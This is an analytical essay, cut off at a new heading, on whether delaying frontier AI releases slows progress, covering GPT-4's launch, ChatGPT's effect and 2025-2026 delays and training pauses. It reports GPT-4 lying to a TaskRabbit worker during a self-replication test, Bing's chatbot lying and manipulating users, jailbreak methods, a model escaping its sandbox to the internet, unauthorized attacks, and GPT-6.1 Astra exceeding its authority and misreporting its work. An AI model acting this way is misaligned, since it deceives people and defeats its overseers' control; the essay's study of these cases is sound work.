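Releases have become a more important source of money for developers. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. It was also counting on raising another $100 billion, and Fortune reported that it needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors. A company in that position has less to spend on its next model if it holds back the current one. But if its customers switch to a rival, that revenue goes to the rival, and the field may not slow down.

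User data has a similar effect, though developers also use some of it to make models safer. OpenAI used data from people's use of its earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules. Delaying a model's release therefore also delays some of the information a developer needs to make the next one safer.

### Using a model to build its successors

Outside researchers began using GPT-4 for AI research soon after its launch. *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (April 2023) tested whether the model could help design better neural networks, the kind of program GPT-4 itself is based on. The researchers called their results tentative, but they thought GPT-4 might speed up scientific research and advised caution in using it that way. They needed access to the model, so delaying its release would have delayed their experiments.

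OpenAI's own programmers did not have to wait for a release, and neither do staff at any developer that uses its own models internally. This matters much more now than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at helping to build the next generation. He heads one of these developers and has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but his opening argument includes no measurement of the change.

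Outside measurements show rapid progress, although they can't confirm his explanation. METR estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026, it found that the task length at which models had a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. At an 80% success rate, the longest task length was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

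In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The result METR added for the model in May was the highest it had recorded, at or beyond the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. The model was an advance even without a public release, and Anthropic's staff could use it.

If Amodei is right about the cause, delaying a release slows progress less than it would have in 2023, because a larger share of the acceleration now comes from work inside the companies. Outside researchers would still have to wait for the model, which could leave them further behind the developers.

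### Why changed forecasts do not show changed progress

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. It asked a separate group when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined forecasts.

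| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio about the newest survey.

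OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer in that time, after moving only one year in the previous six. A forecast can change when people learn about progress that has already happened, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that the two releases sped up AI.

Suppose machines will reach this level in 2045 whatever OpenAI does. A researcher who has not followed language models closely guesses 2060. She then tries ChatGPT, realizes that the technology is further along than she thought, and revises her guess to 2047. Her forecast is now 13 years earlier, but the true date hasn't changed. Delaying ChatGPT would only have delayed her revision.

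Other answers suggest that much of the change was of this kind. If progress itself had accelerated greatly, forecasts for specific tasks should also have changed a lot. But for the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. The share of researchers who said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it rose only from 56% to 60%, and it had been 67% in 2016. However, that question covers several years of each person's career, so it could easily miss a recent acceleration.

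The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than a year of events does. In 2023, some researchers gave the year in which they expected a certain probability, and others gave the probability for a certain year. The first wording put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Wording alone doesn't explain the change since 2022, because AI Impacts used both versions each time, and even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. But a date from such a survey can't be treated as a measurement of the technology.

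Survey results also depend on who answers. The newest survey had a response rate of about 10%, and its organizers think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. For the same test, the median forecaster with a strong record said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

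Shorter forecasts can cause acceleration, even if they don't measure it. A company whose leaders come to believe that advanced AI is 20 years away instead of 40 has more reason to invest in it now. ChatGPT could have shortened researchers' forecasts without changing the pace of their work at first, and some acceleration could have followed as companies responded to the shorter forecasts.

### How much sooner? Christiano and his critics

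Christiano made one of the few attempts to quantify how much sooner a release brings advanced AI. He estimated the effect of ChatGPT during an argument in the comments on his post about whether his RLHF research had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. He thought the research had not done harm, partly because other people would have developed the method anyway.

One commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. By the commenter's rough estimate, total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. Perhaps half of that varied from year to year, and half of the variation depended on which products succeeded, so product success would affect $50 billion to $125 billion of investment. ChatGPT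 would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that amount to have added $10 billion.

Christiano at first thought the figure unreasonable. Many other events could be said to have a similar effect, and he suspected that together these effects would exceed the total variation in investment. He later corrected part of this reasoning. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000. If a hundred independent causes each have a typical effect of $10 billion, each contributes 10² = 100, for the same total of 10,000. Many events could therefore each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the total variation.

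Christiano could accept an increase of 2% to 5% in AI investment, using the commenter's broad definition. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size might bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that a one-year increase would bring it less than a week closer. Overall, he estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, though he said he had not thought about it much.

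The commenter's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, on the view that the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, making each dollar count three to five times as much. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anyone could yet see. Another participant thought the assumed investment totals were too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each would need about 55,000 people to work on it, on ordinary assumptions about salaries and equipment. This participant guessed that the four spent $50 billion combined, which would make an extra $10 billion a much larger share.

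Most of the inputs to these estimates are guesses, and the estimates were made within months of ChatGPT's launch, before most of the spending it may have caused. They roughly agree, though, that the acceleration is weeks or a few months rather than years.

The main disagreement is about whether the investment that followed a release would soon have happened anyway. Christiano thought people had badly underestimated language models and would soon have realized this even without ChatGPT, "probably at the GPT-4 release". He suggested asking how much investment a release brought forward and by how long, instead of counting all the investment that followed it.

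His critic doubted that a replacement was so close. Apart from Anthropic, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training, which the critic considered essential to ChatGPT's success. As evidence, the critic cited Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which behaved erratically and had reportedly not had this training. But the claim that it lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Christiano believed that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training on examples of good conversations.

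One participant in the discussion suggested that releases could also slow AI down, because sudden breakthroughs might alarm the public and increase support for regulation, and large companies might welcome rules that were harder on their smaller competitors. There was some movement in this direction in 2023, when two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to consider regulating it. The critic instead expected regulation to become much harder once Microsoft and Google had committed to the race. An estimate that counts only investment leaves out these possible effects on regulation.

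### A six-month delay in numbers

A calculation shows why replacement matters. It assumes that releasing a model permanently raises the pace of the whole field by 20%. This figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. One month of progress means what the field would achieve in a month at the old pace.

If the developer releases the model now, the field makes 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 months of progress in the next six months, compared with 6 if the developer waits. After six months, the field moves at the faster pace in both cases, so the gap stays at 1.2 months of progress. At that pace, covering the gap takes 1.2 ÷ 1.2 = 1 month, so the six-month delay makes every later milestone arrive one month later.

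If a rival launches a similar product during the delay and causes the same surge, the delay holds the pace down only until that launch.

| What happens during the six-month delay | Progress forgone | Later milestones arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No rival launches a similar product | 1.2 months | 1 month later |
| A rival causes the same surge after four months | 0.8 months | About 20 days later |
| A rival causes the same surge after two months | 0.4 months | About 10 days later |
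| A rival causes half the surge after two months | 0.8 months | About 20 days later |
| A rival causes the same surge at once | None | No later |

The gain also depends on the assumed 20% increase. With no rival, a six-month delay would gain about nine days if the permanent increase were 5%, and two months if it were 50%. In this calculation the gain cannot exceed the length of the delay.

The lasting effect of a delay also depends on the increase in pace being permanent. If the release raised the pace by 20% for only a year, it would add 2.4 months of progress whenever it took place. A six-month delay would postpone that year of faster progress, and a milestone that fell in the meantime would arrive later. But once that year was over, the field would be in the same position as if the developer had not waited.

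The same arithmetic helps to explain the disagreement about ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same surge without ChatGPT, as Christiano thought likely, then ChatGPT brought the surge forward by 15 weeks. His estimate of one to four weeks would correspond to a permanent increase in pace of about 7% to 36%. ChatGPT would have had to more than double the pace of the field to reach his critic's lower figure of 8 weeks. The upper figure of 16 weeks is impossible on this assumption, because it is longer than the 15 weeks between the launches. The critic must have expected a replacement to take longer to arrive or to have less effect.

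## What did the months before GPT-4's launch achieve?

OpenAI spent most of the time between August 2022 and March 2023 making GPT-4 safer and more useful. In the middle of that period it also launched ChatGPT, and Google reorganized its AI work in response, so the race OpenAI was worried about had already begun before GPT-4's delayed release.

### August 2022 to March 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
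| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes GPT-4's main training, starts preparing for the launch and begins recruiting outside testers |
| Mid-November | OpenAI's leaders tell staff to release a chatbot within two weeks |
| 23 November | A user complains on Microsoft's support site about a rude chatbot called "Sidney" |
| 30 November | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5 |
| December | Google's managers declare a "code red" |
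| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its new Bing, which runs on an early GPT-4 |
| 10 March | OpenAI's staff run adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 |
| 14 March | OpenAI launches GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing has been using it |
| Later in March | Google opens Bard to the public, and an open letter calls for a pause in training more powerful models |

OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4's launch in early August and released the model a little over seven months later. Users of the Bing preview got an early version five weeks before the official launch, about six months after preparations began.

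### ChatGPT in two weeks

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early the next year, with a few chatbots so that people could try it. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that OpenAI's executives then changed their minds. According to people with knowledge of the company, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that launching an older model quickly would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3. The announcement of the new plan confused some of them, because they had been working towards GPT-4 all year.

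Inside Retail identifies the rival as Anthropic. Rumors about Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI had earlier considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to four people familiar with the matter.

If this is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude did not prevent a race. This account also lends some support to the forum commenter's guess that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had heard about Claude. A company that holds back a model has trouble keeping the model secret, and a rival that hears of it may hurry to launch first.

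The sources for both accounts are anonymous. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had been working on a chat interface, did not respond to a request for comment. In public, the company spoke of low expectations for the product. Altman introduced ChatGPT as an "early demo", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very impressed by it, as Willison (2025) recalls. Those remarks fit a hurried launch, but they don't show whether fear of a rival caused it.

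ChatGPT's technology had received more than two weeks of testing, because OpenAI had already sold access to similar models. But when the company thought someone else might launch first, it changed its plans within days, while the model it considered riskier stayed in preparation.

### An early GPT-4 in Bing

OpenAI's partner Microsoft gave the public access to GPT-4 before OpenAI did. On launch day, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model, according to GeekWire.

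Bing's chatbot insisted that false information was correct and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses, according to Fortune (2023). Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. After users reported insults, lies and sulking, Microsoft restricted the chatbot's responses. It took several months of work before people could again have long conversations with it without such outbursts.

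Microsoft had probably seen some of these problems earlier. The complaint of 23 November concerned a version that Microsoft had tested in India and Indonesia, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*. A Microsoft spokesperson later seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the chatbot before its wider launch. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first, or what it had learned from it.

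In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious allegation about the Indian test. He told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft ran it without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some of the test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand.

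Microsoft wrote in an account of its safety policies that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. Both statements can be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before the February launch and still have missed the earlier test. But a review before release protects people only if a company treats a test on the public as a release.

The episode also limits how much credit OpenAI can claim for waiting, because Microsoft's users got an unfinished version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still training it to behave better. A developer that shares a model with a partner needs the partner to wait too, and OpenAI either could not make Microsoft wait or chose not to.

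### How OpenAI made GPT-4 safer

OpenAI's main tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this left gaps where the instructions to the human raters were vague. The early model also refused some harmless requests. OpenAI therefore added an automatic grader, GPT-4 itself with a written set of rules. The grader read a request and the model's answer, then put the answer in a category such as a clear refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. Training rewarded the model for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering ones it knew to be safe.

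OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, to teach GPT-4 the difference. It also paid people to try to get around the safeguards, and trained GPT-4 on the results.

OpenAI used a similar method to reduce false statements. GPT-4 answered a question, listed anything it had made up, rewrote the answer without those parts and checked it again, up to five times. OpenAI then trained the model to prefer the corrected answers. The company also used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, so ChatGPT's hurried launch in November did supply some of the feedback that executives had wanted.

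The outside experts looked for dangers that a fixed set of questions might miss. One connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and had it search for a purchasable alternative to a leukemia drug. GPT-4 found one, and the same method might find substitutes for dangerous compounds. OpenAI used the experts' findings to decide which automatic tests to build.

In the system card, OpenAI reported these results for the launch version:

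| Test | Result for GPT-4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for forbidden content | Responded 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Sensitive requests, such as medical advice | Followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Continuing snippets of text from the web | Toxic 0.73% of the time, down from 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points better | The latest GPT-3.5 |
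| Avoiding additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points better | The latest GPT-3.5 |
| Questions designed to elicit common falsehoods | About 60% correct, up from 30% | An earlier version |

The two percentages OpenAI emphasized are relative changes. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40 of 100 forbidden requests (an invented figure), GPT-4 would have responded to about 7. If GPT-3.5 had handled 70 of 100 sensitive requests properly, GPT-4 would have handled about 90.

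These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI measured them with its own tests, and most of the comparisons are with a different model. They do not isolate the effect of the wait. For any one of these measures,

launch version − GPT-3.5 = (launch version − early GPT-4) + (early GPT-4 − GPT-3.5)

Only the first term on the right comes from the months of safety work. The second is the difference between GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4, which had minimal safeguards. The wait achieved less than the published figures imply if the early GPT-4 was already better behaved than GPT-3.5, and more if it was worse. It was quite possibly worse on forbidden requests, because GPT-3.5 already had safety training and OpenAI found that the early GPT-4 posed greater risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods.

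The last row of the table comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but it covers factual accuracy, not dangerous requests. For dangerous requests, OpenAI compared the early and launch versions mainly through examples it said it had picked by hand.

### Tests that OpenAI did not finish

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then examined whether this program, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and a language model account, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself.

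GPT-4 was ineffective at this, though it managed some of the steps. In one test it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC tested several earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in ARC's tests. OpenAI acknowledged that judging these abilities reliably would require ARC to test the released version with fine-tuning.

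OpenAI launched the model without those tests, despite seven months of preparation. Outside testers need the finished model, but OpenAI was still running its own adversarial tests on the launch version four days before the release. This timing was a bigger problem than the length of the wait. A much shorter wait could have allowed a better test if OpenAI had stopped changing the model a few weeks before launch. A few more weeks would also have been much less to ask for than the further six months its forecasters considered.

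People could still get around the launch version's safeguards with "jailbreaks", requests worded to make a model break its rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-4 to answer every question twice, once normally and once as a character who does the opposite. GPT-4 refuses a racist request in its own voice but fulfills it as the character. Another method, among the most effective at the time, was to put the jailbreak in the system message, which business customers use to tell the model how to behave.

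OpenAI had also tested its safeguards mostly in English. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to say more than what it can say, so GPT-4 kept the dangerous abilities of the original model. The safety work made casual misuse harder but protected much less against a determined user.

### A seven-month wait and a one-year lead

OpenAI could probably have waited longer to release GPT-4 without falling behind its competitors. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single index of language models' abilities. GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

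OpenAI had GPT-4 for about 19 months before a rival released a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It spent the first seven of those months, a little over a third, preparing GPT-4 for release. If it had waited another six months and its rivals had kept to their schedules, it would still have launched GPT-4 about half a year before Claude 3 Opus.

This calculation relies on hindsight. In November 2022, OpenAI's executives thought rivals might be close, and they did not know how long their lead would last. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a leader that underestimates its lead takes fewer precautions than that lead allows, which may have happened here.

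The rivals' schedules could also have changed. GPT-4's launch probably pushed them to work faster, so without it they might have taken longer to reach the same level. One of them might instead have used the extra months to launch a popular product first. The index would not have shown that loss, because it measures ability, not the number of customers.

The same wait would be riskier in a closer race. Since Claude 3 Opus took first place, the lead in the index has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A seven-month wait is more than four times as long. But the gaps between successive leaders have shrunk, so a company that loses first place now usually has less ground to make up.

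### Standards, norms and timelines

The wait benefited safety standards most, but only in OpenAI's own work on GPT-4, where OpenAI retrained the model in response to its outside testers' findings. Outside that work, standards came under pressure during the same months. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT, Microsoft ignored a warning about Bing, and Google moved some of its Trust and Safety staff to new AI products. None of those decisions depended on GPT-4's official launch date.

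Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, later described the competition for dominance in AI as a race to the bottom. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. That criticism fits Bing better than GPT-4, although both used versions of the same model.

The wait could affect norms only once other companies knew about it, and OpenAI did not disclose it until the day of the launch. It therefore could not have encouraged anyone to be patient the winter before, though it may have had some influence afterwards. When journalists reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time, they could compare the new schedule with the months spent on GPT-4. When a company publishes how long it tested one model, others can more easily notice if it spends less time on the next.

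In February, by contrast, Microsoft released an unstable chatbot, limited it when users complained, and kept its place in the market. Other companies could conclude that launching too early would bring only a few weeks of embarrassing press coverage.

The wait postponed when rivals and investors saw what GPT-4 could do, but it cannot have done so by the full seven months, because OpenAI had no version fit for the public in August 2022. Most of the benefit of keeping GPT-4 quiet disappeared on 30 November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which alarmed Google and attracted investors.

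The wait may even have contributed to ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's executives were worried about the period before GPT-4 would be ready, and they used ChatGPT to fill it. If they had released GPT-4 in the autumn, they would not have needed a stopgap. But an earlier GPT-4 would not necessarily have caused less acceleration, because a free chatbot based on the stronger model could have alarmed Google at least as much, and a few weeks sooner.

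OpenAI might have slowed the race more by holding back both products until March. Its leaders apparently thought that Anthropic would then launch first. If they were right, the race would have started anyway. But Anthropic had been holding Claude back since the summer, so the threat may have been less urgent than rumored.

### Product preparation or sacrifice?

Much of OpenAI's work in those months was what any company would do before selling a product, since fine-tuning made GPT-4 more useful as well as safer. Human raters preferred the launch version's answers to those of an earlier GPT-3.5 model on 70% of 5,214 real user requests. Bing's behavior in February also suggests that releasing a version from the previous autumn would have embarrassed OpenAI.

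The schedule supports the same reading. According to Khaleej Times, GPT-4 was nearly ready by mid-November, after months of testing, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023. The people who spoke about the chat assistant described a plan to launch it with GPT-4 in March. If March was the plan in November, OpenAI launched GPT-4 on time, and nothing over the winter delayed the release. OpenAI could still have included extra months in the original schedule, but no published document shows that it did.

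The best evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice is that in November it launched a chatbot based on a weaker model than GPT-4, even though it feared losing to a rival and GPT-4 was the strongest language model of the time. A company that cared only about winning might have used GPT-4. But OpenAI might also have chosen the older model for ordinary business reasons, because GPT-4 still gave too many bad answers or would have been too expensive to run for millions of people.

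How much OpenAI lost by waiting is also uncertain. It gave up some months of revenue from GPT-4, but it had ChatGPT to sell from early 2023 and did not fall behind its competitors in capability. The wait was a sacrifice only if OpenAI lost more from it than it gained from a better product and a better reputation.

A few internal records would go a long way towards settling the question:

- The launch plans from August 2022 onwards would show whether OpenAI ever moved the date, and why.
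- Test results for each version, with dates, would show when GPT-4 was first good enough to sell. Any time after that is the part of the wait that needs another explanation.
- The date of the forecasts about acceleration matters because OpenAI cannot have waited on account of predictions it did not yet have. If they arrived in February 2023, they could have affected only the last few weeks.
- Estimates of the revenue that OpenAI expected to lose would show what its leaders thought they were giving up.

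OpenAI has not published these records. The system card is not a fixed record of the launch either, because OpenAI was still revising the technical report that contains it (OpenAI, 2023) in March 2024. The text now mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator released months after GPT-4.

Without those records, ordinary product preparation is the more likely explanation for most of the wait. OpenAI did more safety work than the market required at the time, and users got a better-behaved model because of it. Concern about racing may have added some weeks to the original schedule, but it did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT in November 2022, when the company believed a rival was about to launch.

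## What happened when developers held models back in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several release delays and training pauses since the summer of 2025. Outsiders know more about these than about the delay before GPT-4's release, because the companies gave reasons and often discussed a delay while it was still under way. The reason was nearly always a danger in the model itself, such as its ability to break into computers. No developer presented its own delay as part of an argument for slowing the whole field until November 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next model.

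### Six cases compared

| What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason | Use of the time | What rivals released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | About three weeks, to 5 August 2025, after an earlier postponement | Nobody can take back published weights | More safety tests | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both from China |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | About four months, from February to June 2026, with access for partners from 7 April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Partners improved their defenses, and Anthropic its safeguards | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
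| Some of OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | A security incident and the hacking skill of a coming model | Isolating research computers, more monitoring | Chinese developers kept up almost monthly releases |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days, to 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet | Cutting off internet access and testing the barriers | Claude Opus 5.5 |
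| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, but a successor came out 50 days after the cancellation | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Preparing the successor | Google's first Gemini 4 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Protecting the weights from theft, and better alignment | Security and alignment work, still going on | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

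Developers delayed the release of the open-weight model, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. In the other cases, they interrupted or postponed training, which can also delay later models.

### An open-weight model, three weeks late

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards to copies already in use. OpenAI had not released a new open-weight language model since GPT-2. It planned to publish one in June 2025, but Sam Altman postponed it to later in the summer, saying his researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

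With the release, OpenAI reported that its staff had experimentally fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as high-risk. A few months earlier, critics had faulted the company's safety report on o3-mini for lacking this kind of test, so in this case OpenAI's testing became stricter.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the second postponement, and Zhipu AI published GLM-4.5 later that month. Training takes months, so neither company can have trained its model in response to the delay. If anything, Kimi K2 may have contributed to the delay, because a strong free competitor gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own model, although Altman mentioned only safety.

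### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, replying to a critic in October, said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Customers therefore waited about four months, and for roughly the first two, until the announcement in April, Anthropic had not told the public that the model existed.

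In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Zhipu AI, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. How long this took depends on which starting date is used.

| Starting point | Time until Anthropic's statement about GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic first has Mythos-class models (February) | About 8 months |
| Partners get Mythos Preview (7 April) | About 6 months |
| The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class (9 June) | About 4 months |

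These are upper limits, because GLM-5.3 existed before Anthropic made the comparison and another developer may have reached the same level sooner. They also cover only one ability and rely on Anthropic's own judgment.

The count from April matters most for the partners, because they had at most about six months to strengthen their defenses before a model with public weights came close. According to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorized group also gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

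Amodei wrote that by waiting, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which implies that some of the lead remained in June. Several months would be a long lead, since first place in Epoch AI's index now usually lasts only weeks. But Amodei was defending his company's record, and he gave no test results. A rival can also match a model at one skill, such as hacking, long before it matches it overall.

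Six months is about normal for a Chinese developer, since Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap can be much smaller on some measures. The commentary site Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that it scored 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only two months earlier. An average over many tasks can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill, so this result doesn't mean Kimi had caught up at hacking.

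Anthropic's staff could use Mythos while the company kept it from customers, and the company's research has not slowed down. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches' summary of its report, the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. This supports Amodei's claim in September, made without any measurement, that AI had begun to speed up AI research. However, METR called some of its evidence very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Progress might have been even faster if Anthropic had released Mythos in February and earned more from it, but keeping the model from customers did not prevent the acceleration.

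### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 affected the development of new models. Both concerned reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is reinforced for behavior that earns a reward. In many of these tasks, the model can run code or use other software, so it can do damage before its release.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*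 (2026).

The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run waited longer, until 28 August. Four days after that, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the restart and said the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it may have postponed a more capable model, not just a product launch.

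OpenAI delayed Astra for just under four weeks, much less time than it spent preparing GPT-4, although it considered Astra far more dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began the release two days later.

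OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and from one another, and to monitor far more of its training. It estimated that monitored work takes roughly 20% more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, this would cut the amount of such work OpenAI could do by about 17%, from 120 units to 100. The two-week pause took up about 4% of a year, so the new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pause did, although it can buy more chips and the estimate varies a lot between types of work.

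Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in OpenAI's safety tests. It refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulated tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. As with GPT-4, these tests compare two different models, so they don't show how much the weeks of delay contributed. However, in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an attack that nobody had authorized, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

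On 20 September, less than four weeks after the large run restarted, another research model got around a restriction and reached the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to halt the activity behind the most serious alarms unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The new monitoring evidently worked, but if this alarm was one of the most serious, the human response was slower than OpenAI had said it expected.

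OpenAI then stopped RL training of its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. This went further than the August pause because it also kept staff from using the models for much of their work. The company built offline training environments and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

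OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

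### A model that OpenAI cancelled

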